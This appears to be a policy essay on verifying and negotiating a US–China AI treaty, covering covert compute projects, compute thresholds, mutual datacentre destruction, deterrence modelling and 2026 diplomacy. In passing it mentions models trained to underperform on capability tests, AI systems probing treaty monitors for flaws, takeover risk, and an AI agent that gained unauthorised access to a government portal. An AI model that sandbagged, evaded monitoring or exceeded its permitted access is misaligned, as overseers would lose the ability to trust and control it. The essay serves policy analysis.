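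Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the best show their value only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves at most a tenth of the compute in a small training run but three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A group hiding its research from inspectors and using only eight chips might discard such a method. To find out which of its ideas mattered, it would need many more chips, which would give inspectors a better chance of noticing it.

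Automating research makes this layer harder to judge. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, and a project that employs few people has few potential whistleblowers. But a government faces fewer legal objections to recording everything an AI system does than to recording everything a person does.

| Layer | What exists in late 2026 | What a treaty would still need |
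|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Sales records, export licences, outside estimates from satellite images | A shared register, and a way to trace chips after resale |
| Datacentre inspection | Visits by evaluators whom companies invite | A right of entry for a rival's inspectors |
| Chip use | Companies' own records and voluntary disclosures | Monitoring hardware that both countries trust |
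| Research | Ordinary intelligence work, and models for whistleblowing and interviews from other fields | A legal ban, and protection for foreign informants |

### How large a covert project could be

Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In its scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the project has roughly one two-hundredth as much compute as all the open research.

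The tracing estimate and the project's size are separate assumptions. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, they would miss three million, six times as many as the project has, but these would be scattered among many countries and owners. China has only about 8 per cent of the world's compute before the deal, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. That would be 16 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of them would be 240,000. Plan A therefore already assumes that Beijing hides about twice the share of its chips that inspectors miss on average.

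Alexander reports that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A simple calculation shows why it might take so long. Suppose a project with four times the compute does research only twice as fast. A project with a two-hundredth of the rest of the world's compute would then work about a fourteenth as fast, so it would need about 14 years to do what the others could do in one.

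A project of this size would also be hard to hide. At the rate given by Sastry and colleagues, 500,000 H100s would draw more than 600 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a large power station produces. Newer chips need less power for the same work. A government could spread its chips over dozens of sites, but it would then have more buildings to hide and more staff who might talk. It would also struggle to replace chips that failed.

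The danger depends on what the hidden chips can do as well as on how many chips everyone else has, so the ratio of one to 400 is less reassuring than it looks. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could make 10²⁶ calculations in six days, about as many as a recent frontier training run used.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 500,000 chips will do as much in five and a half years as 200 million do with today's methods. The covert project would still be behind, because the rest of the world would have better algorithms too, but it might have enough effective compute to build something dangerous. The estimate of more than a decade depends heavily on how well Plan A's regulators slow algorithmic progress, since the covert project could use the methods that companies publish.

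Plan A predicts that inspectors will be able to rule out a covert project by 2040, partly with better lie detectors. Existing lie detectors offer little support for this prediction.

### Compute limits and better algorithms

New figures from Anthropic suggest that training a strong model already takes less compute than many people thought. On 4 December, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent progress, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research.

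McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress, after which regulators would have to cut it again.

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, so nearly any of these models would still break the limit, though by a smaller margin than it seemed. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, better algorithms would bring an equally capable model under the limit in a little over four years, or in about three if the frontier model takes only 3 × 10²⁵.

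The disclosure immediately started an argument about Plan A. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another participant thought it meant that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covered most of the year's Claude models and might not include the strongest. Nesov, an outsider, guessed that Fable 5 could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and that a company with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. Even if these guesses are right, a covert project with 500,000 chips could do the final training run in weeks. It would still need many experiments to work out how to do the run, unless it could steal the method or read about it.

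Governments could limit something other than training compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that each company agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss, among other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.

Kaplan objects that this ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while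 allowing the more capable o3.

Limits on pretraining compute would have the same weakness. MIRI's draft partly avoids it by also banning the use of more than 10²³ calculations to further train an existing model.

Kaplan would instead measure a model's ability after all its training, test whether it could evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results. These measurements would be harder to use in a treaty than a count of calculations, because a test of ability works only if inspectors have the model and nobody has trained it to underperform.

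A treaty could also limit the total compute that a company uses for research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that companies have good reason to give their researchers more chips as AI makes them more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of 80 per cent. The equation Tadepalli uses implies that a company would slow its progress by about 40 per cent if it cut research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and kept the same researchers. The real effect would probably be larger, because AI systems that do research run on the same chips.

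A limit on research compute would also cover the many small experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a limit on single training runs misses. But inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary use, so the limit depends on the layer of verification that checks how chips are used, which is not ready.

### What a broken pause would leave behind

Under Plan A, countries hold back progress on algorithms while they build far more chips. If the treaty collapsed, they would resume the race with more computing power than they had when it stopped. Forethought argues in its critique that these extra chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if someone broke the deal.

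| | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The speeds come from an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the figure for 2040 extrapolates very far from that estimate. The explosion might also reach a limit that more chips would not remove. But even if it took a month instead of a day, governments would have very little time to respond.

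Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because researchers in Plan A can publish methods that regulators then forbid companies to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. Because Plan A spreads AI widely, the number of companies and countries able to start a fast intelligence explosion would grow throughout the 2030s.

The pause is less stable if one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, because a government that suspected its rival of trying would be tempted to try first.

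How much this objection matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in human extinction has little to lose from a faster explosion. The objection is much stronger for someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of chips to prevent an explosion, because Plan A could then cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

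Forethought leans towards first stopping chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could switch to building chips, which would take time but wouldn't require anyone to give anything up. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying datacentres and factories that people had come to depend on.

The main advantage of Plan A's approach is that extra chips let companies use safer designs that need more computing power. Better algorithms also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Forethought would reduce this problem with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

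### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the problem by letting each country quickly destroy the other's new compute. The United States would build nearly all its new datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American datacentres. The United States could do the same to China.

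Attacks on these sites would kill fewer people than attacks on datacentres near American or Chinese cities, and both governments would have agreed in advance on what would justify them. That makes the threat less dangerous than the unilateral sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though the threat still has to work very fast.

Slow detection could defeat a treaty. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation in the late 2030s, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A country that cheated might also copy its new model and algorithms to a safe place just before losing its datacentres, and so begin the next race well ahead. A country planning to cheat would probably attack the monitoring system first, perhaps with millions of AI systems searching it for flaws. Forethought proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though people would also need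 AI to look for the same flaws in order to fix them.

The monitoring system could also report violations that never happened. If it did so once in 10,000 days on average, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. If real violations were just as rare, half of all alarms would be false, and a government would have hours after an alarm to decide whether to destroy much of its rival's industry.

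A response to suspected cheating could begin with withholding the messages that keep the chips running. If the alarm was false, the chips would stop and could be restarted later. If they kept running, that would be strong evidence of cheating, because someone must have disabled the mechanism. Taking this step first would make a mistaken attack less likely, but it would also give a country that was cheating more time.

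**Seizing datacentres or striking first** would tempt both sides. A country that broke the treaty could fly in troops to hold its own datacentres, and could destroy its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. A government that feared this would have reason to strike before it was sure the other side was cheating. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own datacentres and out of the countries that host them. Having more members would complicate enforcement. If China could reach some of Europe's datacentres but the United States could not, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European project, and China and Europe might be working together.

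Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's datacentres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American datacentres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and would expect to lose its own. By then these would make up most of the physical economy in both countries. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to loosen controls on chip sales, and far more companies would lobby against destruction on this scale.

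Mutual destruction would not improve China's chances in the race either, because it would leave China further behind. Under Plan A, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. But each country also keeps some older chips in storage that the other cannot destroy, and the United States has ten times as many of these as China. China's leaders would go through with mutual destruction only if they were convinced that a fast explosion would be a disaster for everyone, whoever started it.

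Nuclear deterrence is little help in enforcing Plan A, because it relies on fear of retaliation to stop countries from attacking, whereas Plan A depends on a country bombing datacentres even though it expects retaliation. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

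If the deal broke down and nobody attacked, China would be much closer to the United States in AI than before it signed, because Plan A gives China more chips and access to published American methods. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but one outweighed by the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover.

### How long each side would have to respond

Some of these problems depend on how long a country has to catch a cheat before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a case in which two countries pause AI development and one secretly resumes. The other can respond by restarting its own programme, but only if it finds out before the cheat overtakes it.

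Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it has to cover the last part mostly through its own research.

In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

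T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap at the start, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, δG/a is 4, and the follower takes about twice as long to catch up as its original lag. Gan's full model gives a similar result. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the initial progress, and a follower six months behind needs 12.0 months.

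The result is very different if the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. That research does not slow down as the gap closes, and the follower has more compute than the leader had when it did the same work. In Gan's model, a country's research capacity doubles every year, so six months ago the leader had only 71 per cent of its present capacity. The follower can therefore do the leader's last six months of work in 4.4 months.

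The next question is how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two end up racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, since

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5.

Suppose inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. The chance that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which is 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383. If w falls from 12.0 months to 4.4, m has to be about 2.7 times as high to keep the same chance of detection.

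| | Follower with less compute | Follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time to catch up | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Detections per month needed to deter cheating | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| Most monitoring either country would pay for | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Can an agreement start? | Yes | No |

The follower with less compute is easier to deter, but even that agreement does not last. Compute keeps growing during the pause while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, so a follower that cheats later catches up sooner. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it cheats after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. The necessary monitoring also becomes more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

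How long the agreement lasts, originally 18.9 months, depends heavily on the assumptions. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after detecting a violation, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and countries with equal compute can also start one. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the original agreement to 25.5 months, because safer cooperation is worth more to both.

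Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that every detection is correct. With false alarms, more monitoring could sometimes make an agreement less stable. It is also easier to deter a government from cheating than to stop one that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, such a government would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. To reduce that to 10 per cent, inspectors would need to detect cheating six times as often.

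The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's main calculation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would restart when the 36-month pause ended and still be the first to build AI better than the best human experts. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a full race at 80 per cent. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join the race, and the rival would know it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. Forethought has a similar worry about compute destruction, where a government would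 also have to carry out a threat that hurts itself.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. By 2035 the countries would be close to equal, which shortens the time to respond compared with Gan's result, but chip production would also have slowed, which lengthens it. Forethought quotes growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, or about 60 per cent a year in the middle of that range. In Gan's model, compute quadruples each year.

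For two equal countries, Gan has to assume how large an advantage a cheating country would need. If it needed as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the agreement would last 12.4 months at Gan's rate of compute growth. With Plan A's slower growth, the same formula gives a little over two and a half years, about half the planned pause. If monitoring also cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly six years.

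## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Inspectors can check compliance only if governments sign a treaty, and rivals seldom do. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit AI development.

### What earlier arms control suggests

Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if both built fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why they seldom do. A government will not limit itself unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, but inspections thorough enough to confirm this may also reveal enough to help the inspecting side win a war. A deal is possible only if one government can see enough to be reassured without endangering the other's security. Coe and Vaynman found this difficulty in Iraq after the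 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

AI inspections would also give each country information it could use against the other. A register of chips accurate enough for a treaty would also serve as a list of targets for missiles or hackers. Inspectors who read a company's code to look for forbidden methods could copy the permitted ones for their own country. Monitoring hardware that showed only whether a company's declarations were true would reveal much less.

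Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to see a great deal to find a small violation. AI has both properties. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to negotiate than a limit on military AI because those runs take place in few datacentres.

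**The Baruch Plan** was an American proposal of June 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were set up, and insisted on keeping its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

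An AI treaty could fail over who goes first, a question that also divided Washington and Moscow over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Washington would probably want to count China's chips before it paused American training runs, and Beijing might want relief from export controls before it allowed the count. Each would be giving up something it could not easily get back. Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, though, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and a government that has decided it must have a technology may negotiate without intending to stop developing it.

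**The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty** of 1987 was much more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, with each country's inspectors watching the other's work. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, so rivals can accept a common limit even when one has to give up more.

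The treaty also shows how negotiators can limit what inspectors learn. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made one of the banned missiles and still made a permitted one that looked similar in its container. American inspectors lived outside the factory and could X-ray part of a missile as it left. This let them tell the two types apart without seeing the whole design. A comparable device for AI would distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing the model.

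Aschenbrenner expects a treaty on superintelligence to be more fragile than the missile treaty, because cheating on the missile treaty could not have brought either country dominance. Even that treaty took about six years to negotiate, with a long interruption, and it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### From Lima to Washington

The United States and China have little history of negotiating over AI. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva for the first government talks on it. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and there was no second round before President Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a useful statement of principle, but neither country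 had announced plans to let AI make that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

The next two summits were mainly about trade. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese promises to lift export controls on critical minerals and stop retaliating against American chip companies. These promises affect the AI supply chain but do not restrict what AI systems anyone builds.

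In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders promised a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" and set up a board to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". The term "non-sensitive goods" seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Relations were much worse behind the scenes, where Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

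On 20 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced an agreement at the end of it.

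### What the two governments wrote

The American and Chinese announcements are nearly identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
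| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the US–China "super intelligence" dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government, however, did not use it in its own announcement. If the governments cannot settle on a name, they may find it harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous system.

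China's separate account of the leaders' meeting goes a little further. It says the two countries will jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and affirms that people must keep control of it. The principle of human control is broad enough for almost anyone to accept. A government could say that people control a system because an official can switch it off, even if nobody understands what the system is doing.

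A limit on development would need at least a numerical or other boundary, a way to check compliance, and a response to violations. The September agreement has none of these. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore calls it a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and meant to make rivals more transparent to each other, so that they are less likely to enter a conflict by accident. Either country could comply fully with the agreement while developing AI as fast as it could.

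### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said Trump's upcoming visit to Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua reported no result from the AI dialogue. The two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

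It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. In a Caixin column on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. The leaders' meeting could count as an exchange of views, but it was not the detailed discussion officials had promised. By then, the public record contained no shared definition of a serious incident, no joint testing method and no limit on development.

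Two days before the leaders met, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Why each government might sign or refuse

The American government does not want to lose its lead in AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and after agreeing to the incident channel in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But public concern had grown by September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety and both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said their companies would slow down. Sarah Kreps told ABC News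 that the two countries share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

American politics makes a lasting commitment difficult. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a looser agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal. Trump's warmth towards Xi may make an agreement easier to reach but no more durable. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but MIRI's proposed halt might need to last longer than either leader stays in power.

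After the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, Trump also had reason to seek quick results. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips and would help Trump in agricultural states. Chen added that an easy deal could build trust. It could also let both leaders announce progress while postponing the harder subject.

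China's leaders have a strong reason to prevent an American monopoly on superintelligence. Lonergan notes that they also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule and to international security. In 2021, a Chinese position paper on military AI warned that the technology could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. These fears should make Beijing more receptive to rules that keep people in control of AI, but concern for the Party's rule might also make it just as worried about foreign inspectors.

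Beijing could impose limits on its own companies more easily than Washington could, because it doesn't need a Senate vote or a court's approval, but it would have a harder time convincing outsiders that it had done so. Reporters, courts and company staff who resign in public would help China notice if the United States cheated. China has far fewer such sources of information, so American officials would probably ask for more intrusive inspections there than they would accept at home.

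Chinese policy also ties AI safety to access to technology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for human control and for testing based on a system's level of risk, but it opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that covers American export controls. In 2025, Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote both development and governance. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said after the Washington summit that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly (Xinhua, 28 September).

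These proposals would give China more influence over AI rules and developing countries more access to the technology, but they do not include a limit on AI capabilities. They also make a narrow bargain harder, since the United States would be asking China to accept limits while still denying it chips. Caixin reported that within days of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington added several Southeast Asian companies, including one linked to Alibaba, to an export blacklist.

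### Who gains from slowing down

Officials in both countries have suspected that talk of slowing down is a trick. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Dodge and Hochberg make a version of Trump's argument when they say a general slowdown would help China catch up.

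Some supporters of a treaty see one country's lead as a reason for hope. The country that is behind expects to lose the race, so it should gain the most from a limit and have good reason to comply. To test this argument, suppose each government rates winning the race at 100, losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0, and a deal that keeps the two countries level at 50. Suppose also that, barring a catastrophe, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China 20 per cent.

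China then does better with the deal however safe the race is, because racing is worth at most 20 to it. Racing is worth up to 80 to the United States, so Washington should sign only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 37.5 per cent. If it considers catastrophe much worse than losing, and rates it at −100, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. On these figures, the United States is harder to persuade, and evidence about misalignment could do more to persuade it than any concession from Beijing.

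The result changes if the deal preserves the leader's advantage. Suppose both countries stop adding chips when the United States has seven times as many as China, and China rates that outcome at 12. China should then race unless it puts the chance of catastrophe above 40 per cent. Each government's suspicion could therefore be justified, depending on the kind of limit, because a common ceiling on ability lets the follower catch up while a freeze on chips keeps it behind.

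China's nuclear policy fits this reasoning. For years Beijing refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which might have kept it behind. It argued that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. In 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each.

MIRI's draft agreement sets a common ceiling for new training runs, which should appeal more to Beijing. Plan A also lets China close much of the gap in compute. Under both, the United States would therefore give up more of its advantage, and an American president would have to explain to voters what they got in return. The benefits would include lower risks of a desperate Chinese attack and of losing control of AI. Voters could not easily see either benefit, but they would notice if American companies stopped releasing better models.

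### What an incident channel could do

An incident channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Chinese officials might assume that American intelligence had sent it. A prompt warning from Washington would give them another explanation, and technical details could help them stop the agent. A report on the planned US–China AI safety talks in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), mentions runaway agents as one of the main risks the channel should cover.

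Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were joining the war. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The AI channel still has no comparable description of what a government must report.

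A crisis hotline is of little use if leaders refuse to answer it to show displeasure, and China has not always answered American calls. American officials struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

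A government may also be reluctant to send a warning, because it would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system and might reveal how capable that system was. The other government might not believe the warning, since a state that had launched a cyberattack could pretend that its AI had acted alone. Technical evidence would make a warning more credible, but the best evidence, such as the model's records, would often be what the sender most wanted to keep secret.

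玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested ways to make the channel more specific in October. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one of them failed to report. The account also suggested that the talks include more countries' views. A person involved in the Chinese side of the talks said the governments had left specific questions for November because time was short in September.

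Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. That would go further than Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, since a company could ignore a method its government had only discussed. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the state could start building trust through its own arrangements with China while the federal government moved more slowly. But California could not negotiate export controls or a limit on military AI.

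### Signs of a larger deal

Friendly statements from leaders are weak evidence that a larger deal is near, because they are easy to make. A published list of reportable incidents, with deadlines and named offices on both sides, would show that officials had at least settled the details. A warning that embarrassed the government sending it would be much better evidence, especially if the other government used it to fix a problem rather than to gain a political advantage.

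It will also matter which officials take part. Bessent and He lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks, which suits a bargain over tariffs and chips. A limit on frontier AI would also need the people who run intelligence agencies, armed forces and datacentres. If they began testing monitoring hardware together, even in one datacentre that does no secret work, both governments would learn whether they could accept inspections before a deal depended on them.

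Progress on chips would be an even clearer sign, because the United States kept export controls out of the September talks. Washington might offer to let more chips into inspected Chinese datacentres, or Beijing might offer to account for the chips it already has. Either side would risk something valuable by making its offer, and would begin to settle who goes first.

Nuclear talks could help show whether China would accept a limit on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also discussed nuclear weapons with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). If China accepted a verified limit on its warheads while its arsenal was still much smaller than the American and Russian ones, that would weaken the main historical reason to doubt that it would accept one on AI.

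The dialogue also has to continue when relations worsen. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. The present trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce broke down and officials still responded through the AI channel, that would be better evidence of a willingness to cooperate than another summit held while relations were good.
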